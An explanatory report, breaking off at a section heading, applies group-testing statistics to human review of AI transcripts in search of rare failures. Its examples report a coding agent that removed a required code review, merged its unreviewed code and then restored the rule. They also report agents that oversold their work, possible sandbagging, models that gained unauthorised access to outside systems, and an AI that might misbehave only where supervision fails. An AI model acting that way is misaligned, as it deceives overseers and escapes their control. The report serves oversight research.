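# Grouping AI outputs for human safety review to find rare failures

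## Why rare failures escape ordinary sampling

Safety reviewers check what an AI system wrote or did for behaviour that is harmful or that its developer does not want. They review transcripts, each of which records one conversation with a model or one run by an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A widely used system produces far more transcripts than people can read, and the harmful ones may be one in thousands or rarer. Random sampling works well for finding common problems but badly for finding rare ones, so reviewers group transcripts. How they form the groups greatly affects how many harmful transcripts they find for a given amount of reading.

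### Who reads transcripts, and what for

Before releasing a model, developers read transcripts of its tests to learn how it behaves. *Section 4b*, an unofficial web rendering of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), describes one such audit. A model graded 1,000 evaluation transcripts for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to avoid triggering safeguards. Twenty of them went on to manual review, and one showed possible sandbagging. Researchers also audit the tests themselves. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) searched agents' transcripts for defects such as an answer key that the agent could open.

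Misuse enforcement concerns what users do. From May 2025 to April 2026, an Anthropic classifier meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on its models, so the company had to go back through the logs, using Claude Sonnet 5 to check about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. People then read 62 flagged conversations from outside red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to test it) and, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help.

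Developers also monitor the agents they use internally. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of its coding tool Claude Code, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. Its August 2026 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring, which examines transcripts after the fact, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. People review only about 50 internal agent runs a week, according to a 2026 blog post on ai.rud.is about the company's August risk report. Review can also come late. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar concerns an April 2026 incident that went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic began reviewing evaluation transcripts on July 23.

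### Terms

A failure is a transcript that contains the harmful or unwanted behaviour reviewers are looking for. The failure rate, p, is the share of all transcripts that are failures. A full read is one person's careful reading of one transcript, and review effort here means the number of full reads.

Any check, by a person or a machine, can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a failure when one is present, and its miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags a transcript, or a group of transcripts, with no failure in it. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate determines most of the workload. One of the AI scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested, which looked for agents with improper access to the answers, had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.16. In a set of 100,000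 transcripts with ten failures, a check with those rates would flag about seven of the failures and about 16,000 harmless transcripts.

A batch is any set of transcripts that reviewers handle together. The word covers three arrangements:

- A pool first gets one verdict as a whole, and reviewers open it only if that verdict is positive. The saving comes from the pools that nobody has to open.
- A cluster is a set that reviewers put together because its transcripts resemble one another or share a source, such as one user or one test environment.
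- A queue is a set that a person reads one transcript after another in a session, giving each its own verdict.

The same fifty transcripts can be a cluster by origin and a queue by the way someone reads them. It still pays to keep the words apart, because a pool can hide one failure among many harmless transcripts, while the trouble with a queue is the reader's attention. (Batching prompts on a chip during inference, which engineers do to use the hardware efficiently, is another matter altogether.)

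### What 2,000 random reads find

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, ten of which are failures, and reviewers can read 2,000 in full. The failure rate is p = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Nobody knows how many failures there are or which transcripts they are. Reading 2,000 transcripts is a substantial effort that would take forty weeks at 50 manual reviews a week.

If 10 of 100,000 transcripts contain a failure, a random sample of 2,000 will include 0.2 failures on average. Each failure has a 2% chance of being sampled, so the probability that the sample misses all ten is about 0.98^10, or 82%. In that case, reviewers will find no failures, however carefully they read. The sample has only about an 18% chance of including at least one.

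In a long stream of transcripts with failure rate p, the chance that n random reads include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. At p = 0.0001, that is about 30,000 reads. The fixed stock of 100,000 transcripts requires slightly fewer, about 25,900, because readers never draw the same transcript twice, so each harmless one they read raises the failure rate among the rest. Both figures are more than twelve times the budget.

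Human readers also miss some of the failures they read. If a reader recognises a failure with sensitivity s, then s × p replaces p in the formula. Mohl and colleagues use 0.8 as a conservative assumption for human graders. At that value, the chance of recognising a failure in 2,000 reads drops from 18% to 15%, and a 95% chance takes about 32,400 reads from the stock of 100,000.

The table shows how quickly random sampling loses its grip as failures get rarer. It assumes a perfect reader and independent draws.

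| Failure rate | Failures expected in 2,000 reads | Chance of at least one | Reads for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (1 in 50) | 40 | almost 100% | about 150 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2 | 86% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.2 | 18% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.02 | 2% | about 300,000 |

A clean sample still carries some information, and statisticians have a short rule for how much. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n reads in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Find the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

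(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a reviewer reads n outputs and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95% of such samples. For 2,000 outputs, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. In a stock of 100,000, that allows for about 150 failures, fifteen times the actual number. If the reviewer catches only 80% of the failures they read, the bound rises to about 0.19%.

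Mohl and colleagues ran the same calculation for benchmark audits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a given defect, a reader who always catches the defect needs to read 59 transcripts without finding it. A reader who catches it only half the time needs to read 119. Mohl and colleagues add that without an extremely large sample it is "functionally impossible to rule out very low error rates", and argue that such rates are probably acceptable in a benchmark. That is reasonable, since a few bad items in a thousand barely change a score, but even one case may be unacceptable when the failure is an agent breaking into a company's servers.

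### How rare is rare?

Some bad behaviour is common enough for a random sample to catch. In 2026, researchers examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for "overselling", where the agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens the review of its own work without the user's permission. In one session, the agent removed the requirement for an approving review before changes to the main code branch, merged its unreviewed code, and then restored the requirement. Some of the sessions came from the researchers' own use of coding agents, and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers that held about 6,000 sessions when its description was published. The researchers reported severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

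A language model, Claude Opus 5, rather than a person, judged each of the 8,600 transcripts against a written rubric. It marked whether the behaviour was present, whether the case was hard to judge, and whether it was severe, meaning that the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences such as unreviewed code going live. Another model had drafted the rubrics from a plain description of the behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where needed. They then tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves. After several rounds, they added a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the severe ruling. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and adjusted the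 rubrics again.

The procedure leans toward undercounting severe cases. The main concern was false alarms among these cases, and the rubric required the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe. Omissions, such as an agent that never launches a required review but calls the work ready, were also harder to spot than active misbehaviour, because the judge has to check the whole transcript for something that is missing. The 1.9% and 1.8% are therefore rates of what the judge marked, and the true rates could well be higher. They also don't describe a typical user, since a single person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because they contained explicit review rules for the agents to break.

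*One note in three* (2026) examines how much the counting method can affect a measured failure rate. It is a census of errors in clinical notes by three AI scribes, products that write up a consultation for the clinician. Twelve search passes over every note proposed 13,678 candidate errors. Those that passed a filter for importance went to two models from different families, each instructed to refute the finding if that was at all defensible. The paper concludes that a failure rate depends on both the system and the method used to count its failures, and that differences in method alone could explain the wide spread in rates among earlier human audits. Any rate for AI misbehaviour needs the same caution, especially when a model did the counting.

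Even allowing for all this, random sampling works at a rate of 1.9%. A random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain about 38 severe cases of monitor evasion, and reading fewer than 160 sessions would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The sandbagging audit found one possible case in 1,000 transcripts, which puts it a step further down the table, although a single case gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

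The most serious incidents are much rarer, and their measured rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, comprising six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. If all six runs were in that set, the failure rate there was about 1 in 23,500, the same order of magnitude as the example of ten in 100,000. The company later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which brought the total to seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. Both rates are correct for their own set, and the gap between them shows how much reviewers gain by knowing where failures are likely to be, which they could not have learned from a random sample of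 the 481 million.

The failures that matter most may also be rare because the AI system chooses when to cause them. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a system intending to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. Ordinary benchmarks cannot measure such behaviour because their samples are too small. If this hypothesis is right, sampling without regard to when supervision will fail is close to the worst way to look for these failures.

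### Three goals, three designs

People who say they want to "catch rare failures" may have quite different goals, and a review that suits one can be useless for another.

Sometimes the aim is to find every failure, usually because each has a victim who must be told or damage that someone must repair. Random sampling would then require reading almost everything. For a 95% chance of including all ten failures in the stock of 100,000, reviewers must read about 99,500 transcripts. Even if they read them all, with a sensitivity of 0.95 per transcript, they would find all ten only about 60% of the time. Reviewers can instead check every transcript quickly and a small share closely. Anthropic's wider search worked this way. A first scan checked the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the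 same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result depends on both stages, and a failure that left no trace of the kind the first scan looked for never reached the second. The earlier search failed to find the fourth incident for a more basic reason. Anthropic had used an agent to assemble the 141,000 transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. The incident was in that set, so even a perfect review of all 141,000 would not have found it.

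Finding at least one failure of each kind is a more modest aim. A developer who wants to fix a fault may need one clear example and learn little from the next forty. Suppose seven of the ten failures are of one kind and each of the other three is the only one of its kind. A random sample of 25,900 has a 95% chance of containing some failure, but only a 26% chance of containing any particular one of those three. A more varied sample helps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests that reviewers sample across transcripts of different lengths, take some from each score category, and deliberately oversample small but critical categories, such as conversations about mental health crises, which might be 5% of the total. Developers can also look for new kinds of failure before they occur in use. For a series of case studies, Anthropic devised settings in which an agent's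 failure would plausibly do harm, ran models through simulations of them, and reviewed the transcripts by hand. Such work shows that a behaviour can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

To estimate how often failures occur, reviewers need to know each transcript's chance of being selected. They can oversample suspicious transcripts if they correct for it afterwards. Mohl and colleagues selected up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for human grading, then weighted each by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without this correction, oversampling suspicious transcripts would make failures look more common than they are.

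The size of the sample depends on how precise the estimate has to be. By the same paper's calculations, about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a rate of 10% or less to within five percentage points, which is precise enough to judge a benchmark. That margin is too wide to be useful when the rate is 0.01%. For rare failures, the margin has to be a fraction of the rate itself. To estimate the rate to within half its value, a random sample must contain about fifteen failures, which means reading about 150,000 transcripts at a rate of 0.01%. UK AISI lists estimating probabilities too small for random sampling as an open research problem.

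Whichever goal reviewers choose, they also need to know their sensitivity, the share of failures they catch, and rarity makes that hard to measure too. Monitors are automated systems, usually language models, that score or flag transcripts before people see them. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released a labelled dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts because the field had few ways to measure how accurate its monitors were. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed failures for a usable estimate of a scanner's sensitivity. To collect that many, people must screen about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten is a failure, and about a million if one in 10,000 is.

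## One verdict for a whole group

Reviewers who sample transcripts at random spend nearly all their effort clearing harmless ones one at a time, whereas pooling lets them clear many at once. The method goes back to the Second World War, when the US government gave every man called up for service a blood test for syphilis. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, suggested that the laboratory mix blood from several men and test the mixture. If the mixture showed no trace of the disease, that one test would clear the whole group. Otherwise, the laboratory would separately test the blood it had kept from each man.

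Dorfman's five-page note founded the field of group testing. He wanted to find every infected man, so he couldn't inspect only a sample. He also thought pooling might slightly reduce inspectors' mistakes, because it makes the work less tedious and leaves money for a more sensitive test.

### Dorfman's procedure

Put the transcripts into pools of k, and suppose that each one is a failure with probability p, independently of the others. Every pool needs one verdict, which comes to 1/k verdicts per transcript. A pool contains no failure with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Otherwise its verdict is positive, and reviewers read all k transcripts in it. Counting pool verdicts and full reads alike as checks, the expected number of checks per transcript is

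C(k) = 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When pk is small, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is close to pk, so the cost is about 1/k + pk. Larger pools shrink the first term and raise the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at k = 1/√p, and the cost there is about 2√p. (If failures come in clumps, pooling neighbouring samples costs less than this, according to *Positively Correlated Samples Save Pooled Testing Costs* (2020).)

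For the 100,000 transcripts with ten failures, the best pool size is 100. Reviewers judge 1,000 pools, then read an average of about 995 transcripts from the positive pools, for a total of about 1,995 checks. Ten failures can make at most ten pools positive, so the total never exceeds 2,000. A random sample of 2,000 transcripts has an 18% chance of including even one failure. Dorfman's procedure finds all ten with no more checks than that, if judging a pool takes the same effort as reading one transcript in full and the verdict is always correct.

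This leaves little margin, though. If reviewers know only the failure rate, and the number of failures varies from one stock to the next, Dorfman's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 314 checks. Reviewers would then need more than 2,000 checks about four times in ten.

Nobody knows p in advance, but a poor guess does limited damage. Pools of 50 or 200, half or twice the best size, both take about 2,500 checks, a quarter more than the minimum. The failure rate itself has a much larger effect:

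| Failure rate | Best pool size | Checks for 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | about 27,400 |
| 0.1% | 32 | about 6,280 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1,995 |
| 0.001% | 316 | about 630 |

Random sampling works badly when failures are rare, but pooling saves more tests the rarer they are. In Dorfman's table, pooling saves 41% of tests when one man in ten is infected and only 1% when three in ten are.

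### What a verdict on text costs

Dorfman set two conditions for pooling to be worthwhile: the defect must be rare, and observing a group must be easier than observing its members separately. Blood testing meets the second condition because a laboratory can analyse a mixture of five samples with the same effort as a single sample. Pooling reduces only the number of analyses, since someone still has to draw blood from every man.

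Text doesn't mix. A person who must say whether any of 100 transcripts contains a failure has to look at 100 transcripts, or at something that stands in for them. To allow for this, let a pool verdict cost a + bk full reads, where a is a fixed cost per pool and b is the cost of looking at each transcript in it. The cost per transcript becomes

a/k + b + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a = 0, nothing in this formula falls as k grows, so the best pool size is 1 and pooling gains nothing. If b = 0.005, a glance takes 1/200 as long as a full read. Glancing at all 100,000 transcripts then takes as long as 500 full reads, and reading the ten failures adds ten more. This is far less work than reading everything, but the whole saving comes from glancing. If the reader can't judge a transcript without reading it properly, b is 1, and the pool verdicts alone take 100,000 reads.

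With a fixed cost, the best size is about √(a/p) and the cost per transcript is about b + 2√(ap). Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.005. If a full read takes half an hour, that means six minutes for each pool and nine seconds for each transcript in it. The best pool size is then about 45, and the whole review costs roughly 1,400 reads:

| Pool size | Cost of pool verdicts | Reads in positive pools | Total |
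|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,500 | 10 | 20,510 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 100 | 2,600 |
| 45 | 944 | 449 | 1,393 |
| 100 | 700 | 995 | 1,695 |
| 200 | 600 | 1,980 | 2,580 |

Dorfman's pool size of 100 still fits the budget here, but it costs about 300 reads more than necessary.

When a is larger than p, pooling saves (√a − √p)² reads per transcript compared with quick looks at single transcripts. With a = 0.2, it saves about 19,100 reads over the whole stock. With a = 0.001, which is less than two seconds of a half-hour read, it saves about 47, which would hardly justify the work of organising the pools.

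Whatever the pool size, the effort per transcript can't fall below b. With 100,000 transcripts and 2,000 reads, b has to be below 0.02 even if nothing else uses any reads. If a is 0.2, b can be at most about 0.011, or about twenty seconds per transcript. Spotting a slur in a short chat may take less time than that, but spotting a subtle act of sabotage in a long coding session will take much more.

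### Where a fixed cost could come from

The most obvious way to get one verdict for a whole group is to have a person judge a summary of it. A model might condense 45 transcripts to a page. The page takes about as long to read whether it covers 20 transcripts or 60, but if the model left the failure out, the person has no way to find it.

A joint report keeps more of the detail. It might explain the task and the agent's rules in a heading, then give each transcript one line that quotes its most suspicious action. The reader reads the heading once per pool and one line per transcript, so a and b are both above zero. This works best if the transcripts come from the same task, because the reader of a mixed pool needs a new explanation at every line.

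A model can also read the pool and give the verdict itself. Liang and Zou (2020) tried this for image moderation in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*. They modified a neural network, without adding parameters, to check a group of images in one pass. The network then rechecked only the images in groups that tested positive. With up to 16 images per pass, the method cut total computation by more than 73% and improved detection.

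That result is about computation, and it depends on processing several images with roughly the work needed for one. A language model has to process every word of every transcript, so the computation grows with the total length of the pool. It can mainly share the instructions between transcripts, which saves a good deal of computation when the rubric is long and the transcripts are short, but very little when the transcripts are agent runs hundreds of pages long.

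Machine pools are even harder to justify if people's time is the only scarce resource. A model's verdict then requires no full reads, so a and b are both zero and the best pool size is again 1. The model should judge each transcript separately, and people should read only those it flags. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began this way. Machine pools make sense if computation is also limited, or if the model can detect a failure only by comparing several transcripts.

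### Splitting positive pools

In Dorfman's second stage, reviewers mostly read harmless transcripts that share a pool with a failure. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019), a survey of the field, describes an early improvement by Sterrett. Reviewers read a positive pool one transcript at a time and stop at the first failure. They then get a new verdict on the unread remainder, which is usually clean. On average, they read about half of each positive pool. If every verdict counts as one read, as Dorfman assumed, the total for pools of 100 falls from 1,995 to about 1,515, and pools of about 140 lower it to 1,430.

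Repeated halving goes much further:

1. Get a verdict on the pool. If it is negative, stop.
2. If it is positive, get a verdict on half of the pool.
3. If that half is positive, continue with it. If it is negative, the failure must be in the other half, so continue there without a verdict on it.
4. Repeat until one transcript is left.

Finding a failure in a positive pool of 100 takes at most seven further verdicts instead of 100 reads. Because searching a pool now takes so few verdicts, the pools should be far larger, with about one failure in each. The stock of 100,000 would be split into ten pools of 10,000. Finding a failure then takes at most 14 halvings, and one more verdict shows whether the rest of that pool is clean. The whole search needs at most 160 verdicts.

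Reviewers can instead split each positive pool into three, which takes fewer rounds. Armendáriz, Ferrari and colleagues (2020), in *Group testing with nested pools*, studied designs in which every positive pool splits into smaller pools of equal size, for any failure rate below about 31%. They conjecture that the best pool sizes are successive powers of three, except that the largest pool is sometimes four times the size of the next. At a failure rate of 0.01%, reviewers would start with pools of 6,561, then go to 2,187, 729 and so on down to 3, and finally to single transcripts. By their formula, this takes nine rounds and about 243 checks. With just one more round than Dorfman's design, reviewers could split pools of about 460 into pools of about 21 and then into single transcripts, which takes about 650 checks, a third of Dorfman's total.

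These totals count verdicts, but a verdict on 10,000 transcripts takes much more work than a verdict on three. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.005, halving pools of 10,000 takes around 1,500 reads, slightly more than Dorfman's procedure with pools of 45. Halving needs few verdicts, but they cover the stock about three times, once in the first round, once during the halving and once in the final check of the remainder. Smaller starting pools avoid most of this repetition. With pools of about 450, halving takes about 620 reads, including 500 for the first look at each transcript.

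### The counting bound

There is a limit to how few yes/no verdicts can be enough. Ten failures can be distributed among 100,000 transcripts in about 2.8 × 10⁴³ ways. A series of T yes/no verdicts has 2ᵀ possible results. If the results are to identify the failures with certainty, each of those ways must lead to a different one, so T must be at least

log₂(2.8 × 10⁴³) ≈ 144.

This is the counting bound, and it holds however reviewers choose the pools. With 134 verdicts, slightly below the bound, the best possible chance of success is less than 1 in 1,000, according to a formula from Aldridge and colleagues. The best methods come very close to the bound. Mirza, Karamchandani and Balachandran (2024), in *Cascaded Group Testing*, cite a refined form of halving that never needs more than one verdict per failure beyond the bound, or about 154 verdicts in total here.

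Dorfman's procedure is so far above the bound because most of its verdicts are predictable. A verdict provides the most information, one bit, when yes and no are equally likely. At a failure rate of 0.01%, this requires a pool of about 6,900 transcripts. A pool of 100 contains a failure only 1% of the time, so its verdict provides about 0.08 bits.

No human review comes near the bound of 144 verdicts, because a person would have to judge correctly, again and again, whether thousands of transcripts contain a single failure. The bound also doesn't count reading time. Every transcript must go into at least one pool, where somebody must look at it. If a full read takes half an hour, a person looking once at all 100,000 transcripts in the time of 144 full reads would have less than three seconds for each. One wrong verdict also sends a halving search into the wrong half, and errors become more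 likely as pools grow.

So the bound is useful mainly for machine checks, which can run over the same text many times. For people, the lower limit is the number of transcripts multiplied by b.

### Overlapping pools

Halving is slow because reviewers need the verdict on one group before they can start on the next. They can instead put every transcript into several pools, collect all the verdicts at the same time, and then work out which transcripts must be failures.

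*Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) describes two simple ways to decode the results. The COMP rule clears every transcript that appears in at least one negative pool and flags the rest. If the verdicts are correct, it never misses a failure, but it can flag a harmless transcript when every pool containing it also contains a failure. The "definite defectives" rule clears transcripts in the same way, but flags one only if it is the sole uncleared transcript in some positive pool, because nothing else could have made that pool positive. With correct verdicts, this rule never flags a harmless transcript, but it may miss a failure.

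For the running example, about 210 pools would be enough, with each transcript placed in 14 of them at random. Each pool then holds about 6,700 transcripts and is positive about half the time. A harmless transcript is not cleared only if all 14 of its pools are positive, a chance of about 1 in 16,000. COMP would flag the ten failures and about six harmless transcripts, and a person could read all sixteen in a day or so.

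The choice between the two rules depends on what happens to the flagged transcripts. In *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*, McMorrow and Scarlett (2025) contrast containing a dangerous infection, where it is worth quarantining a few healthy people, with tracing illegal activity, where a false accusation does serious harm. Similarly, a developer choosing transcripts for people to read can accept some false flags, but one that suspends accounts automatically needs to avoid them. McMorrow and Scarlett also show that when failures are as rare as ten in 100,000, fixing the pools in advance need not take many more verdicts than choosing them one by one, at least in the limit of very large collections of transcripts.

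Overlapping pools are inefficient for human readers because each transcript appears in 14 pools, so reviewers have to read it 14 times. At b = 0.005, that means 7,000 reads before anyone opens a flagged transcript. Laboratories avoid this problem because adding a drop of blood to another mixture takes little extra work.

### Verdicts that say more than yes or no

A reader who finds a failure in a pool usually knows which transcript it was in, but a plain "yes" doesn't record this. Mirza and colleagues study cascaded testing, in which a test checks the items in a set order and identifies the first defective one, or reports that there is none. To find ten failures, reviewers run the test on the whole stock, remove the failure it identifies, and repeat on the rest. Ten verdicts find all ten failures, and an eleventh confirms that none remain if nobody knew the number beforehand. This is far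 below 144 because the counting bound applies only to yes/no verdicts, while a cascaded verdict can identify any one of 100,000 transcripts.

For a human reader, a cascaded test means reading the outputs in order and stopping at the first failure. After each failure, the reader continues from there, so the ten verdicts together require one pass through the entire stock, and eleven verdicts can require 100,000 full reads.

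Naming the failure does help, however, when a pool verdict takes little effort. If a positive verdict in the earlier example of joint reports on pools of 45 also names the suspicious transcript, reviewers can read that one in full and check the rest of the pool with a second quick verdict, instead of reading all 45. The total falls from 1,393 reads to about 960. This is easy to add, since a model that flags a pool can be told to quote the passage that led to the flag.

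Reviewers can also fix the reading order in advance, so that several readers or models work in parallel on differently ordered lists, but the savings are then much smaller. Mirza and colleagues prove that at least 30 lists are needed to guarantee finding ten failures, because an early failure in a list hides the later ones.

Tran and colleagues consider verdicts on whether the number of failures in a pool reaches a chosen threshold, such as three. These verdicts are yes/no, so the counting bound still applies. If reviewers can choose each pool after seeing the last verdict, ordinary testing comes close to the bound, so thresholds add little. Thresholds help more when the pools are fixed in advance and failures are fairly common. They would be almost useless in the running example, because the chance that even one of the 1,000 pools contains two failures is only about 4%. They would be more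 informative if one faulty setting had caused a run of failures in the same pool.

Dorfman proposed a related method for defects that vary in degree, such as impurity in a chemical. A mixture of n samples has their average impurity, so the inspector tests each sample separately whenever the mixture exceeds 1/n of the permitted limit. This catches every sample over the limit. Reviewers could do the same with the average of a monitor's suspicion scores, but for a pool of 100 transcripts they would have to check each one whenever the average exceeded 1% of the limit. As Dorfman pointed out, the method saves work only if ordinary samples are far below the limit. Most monitors give harmless transcripts some suspicion, so nearly every pool would exceed that threshold.

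### Waiting for a pool to fill

Reviewers can pool old transcripts immediately, but transcripts from a system in use arrive over time, so the first one in a pool has to wait for the last. Each positive pool also requires extra reading, which delays the pools after it. If an agent has gained access to something it shouldn't have, these delays may matter more than the number of reads.

Dimitriou and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *Pooled Testing under Congestion*, worked out how such delays change the best pool size. In their model, samples arrive at random at a single laboratory, which tests each pool once and then retests every member of a positive pool. If only the number of tests matters, Dorfman's 1/√p is still right. If the aim is to reduce how long samples wait while the laboratory is busy with another pool, the best size grows only as 1/∛p. At a failure rate of 0.01%, this means pools of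 about 22 instead of 100.

The cube root comes from the variability of the work. A pool is positive with probability about pk and then needs k more tests, which add about pk to the average work per sample, as in Dorfman's formula. But waiting times depend on the average squared work, because a long job delays everything that arrives while it lasts. The extra tests contribute about pk × k² to that average, or pk² per sample after dividing by the pool size. Balancing pk² against 1/k gives k = 1/∛p.

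When the time needed to fill a pool also counts, the best fixed pool size has an upper limit, however rare failures become. A larger pool takes longer to fill, and beyond that limit the extra wait outweighs the tests saved.

Dimitriou and van Leeuwaarden illustrate this with a hospital that pooled PCR tests when demand exceeded its capacity. About 0.43% of samples were positive, so the fewest tests would have come from pools of 16. The hospital used pools of four. With demand set at twice what the laboratory could handle by testing samples singly, the model gives these average times from arrival to result, in units of the average length of one testing stage:

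| Pool size | Share of time the laboratory is busy | Average time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 2.96 |
| 4 | 53% | 2.45 |
| 7 | 35% | 3.00 |
| 16 | 26% | 6.34 |

With pools of 16, the laboratory is idle three-quarters of the time, yet samples wait more than twice as long as with pools of four. About half of the delay comes from waiting for a pool to fill while the laboratory is idle.

Safety reviewers have the opposite problem, since they rarely have idle time. Suppose that 100,000 transcripts arrive in each review period and reviewers can complete 2,000 checks. Dorfman's pools of 100 need 1,995 checks on average, so reviewers would be busy 99.75% of the time. That budget is just enough for a fixed set of transcripts but unworkable for a continuous stream, because whenever more pools than expected contain failures, a backlog builds up that takes a very long time to clear. Smaller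 pools would not help, since pools of 22 would need almost 4,800 checks.

For this situation, Dimitriou and van Leeuwaarden derive a correction to Dorfman's rule. Let c be the number of checks that reviewers can complete per arriving transcript, divided by √p. The best pool size is then (c − √(c² − 3))/√p, and c must be greater than 2 for the review to keep up. In the example, c is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is just too low. If the budget doubled to 4,000 checks per period, c would be 4, the best pool size would be about 39, and reviewers would be busy about 73% of the time. The model assumes that a pool verdict takes equally long for any pool size. This is more realistic for laboratory tests than for reading text, so the best pools for text are probably smaller still.

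Reviewers can also vary the pool size. Dimitriou and van Leeuwaarden also analyse a rule under which a free laboratory starts as soon as a minimum number of samples is waiting, and takes all of them up to a maximum. When failures are rare and capacity is ample, nearly every pool has the minimum size, which should be about 1/∛p if the aim is to shorten the wait behind other pools. The maximum matters only when a backlog has built up. A review team could do the same, using small pools on ordinary days and larger ones after a surge.

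## How errors grow with the size of the group

False negatives and false positives both tend to become more likely as pools grow. Reviewers never open a pool with a negative verdict, so a false negative means they miss the failure in it. After a false positive, they read a whole pool of harmless transcripts.

### Two stages of error

Reviewers find a failure only if the verdict on its pool is positive and the person who then reads the transcript recognises it. If the pool verdict has a sensitivity of 0.7 and the reader 0.8, both happen with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. On average, reviewers find 5.6 of the ten failures in the stock of 100,000. Three more lie in pools that nobody opens, and readers overlook the other 1.4. (This treats the two stages as independent. If the same blatant failures are easy to spot at both stages, reviewers find somewhat more than 5.6.)

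False alarms increase the workload instead. If the stock is divided into 1,000 pools of 100, the failures occupy about ten pools. With a 5% false alarm rate, an average of 49.5 of the 990 clean pools are flagged, and people read 4,950 harmless transcripts, about two and a half times the budget of 2,000 reads. Reviewers also open seven pools that do contain failures, which adds 700 reads. Only about one opened pool in eight contains a failure.

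The same calculation works for any pool size. If S is the sensitivity of the pool verdict and f its false alarm rate, the expected number of full reads per transcript, not counting the pool verdicts, is

S × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) + f × (1 − p)ᵏ ≈ Spk + f.

The last term doesn't depend on k. Halving the pool size halves the reading that each false alarm causes but doubles the number of pools that can cause one. If f stays constant, each percentage point of it adds about 1,000 reads, whatever the pool size. Staying within a budget of 2,000 reads therefore requires a false alarm rate below 2%, even if pool verdicts take no effort. For the joint reports on pools of 45 described earlier, verdicts and correctly opened pools already take about 1,260 reads, so the false alarm rate must stay below about 0.75%.

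So the false alarm rate determines most of the reading effort, and the pool sensitivity affects how many failures are missed. Raising the sensitivity from 0.7 to 1 would add only 300 reads and let readers find 2.4 more failures. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would save almost 4,000 reads without finding any more. With a fixed budget, though, false alarms also lead reviewers to miss failures, because they use up reads. If judging a pool takes as much effort as one full read, the whole review takes the equivalent of 6,650 reads. Reviewers who stop at 2,000 get through only 30% of the outputs and find about 1.7 failures.

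The false alarm rate may also rise with pool size. *Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics* assumes that it doesn't, because a pool of uninfected samples contains no virus however large it is. But each harmless transcript added to a pool is another chance for something to look suspicious. If one harmless transcript sets off an alarm with probability q, a clean pool of k does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If 5% of clean pools of 100 set off an alarm, then about one harmless transcript in 2,000 does. These transcripts add to the workload just as extra failures would, which lowers the best pool size. If judging a pool takes one read, the best size drops from 100 to about 41, and the review takes roughly 4,800 reads.

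Reviewers notice false alarms as soon as they open the pools, but they may never learn about the misses. *Semi-Quantitative Group Testing for Efficient and Accurate qPCR Screening of Pathogens* (Nambiar, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in virus testing. Measuring the miss rate directly would require retesting the people in negative pools, which laboratories don't do. In the example, a team that finds 5.6 failures and corrects only for its readers' mistakes would estimate that the stock contained seven.

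### Dilution in the laboratory

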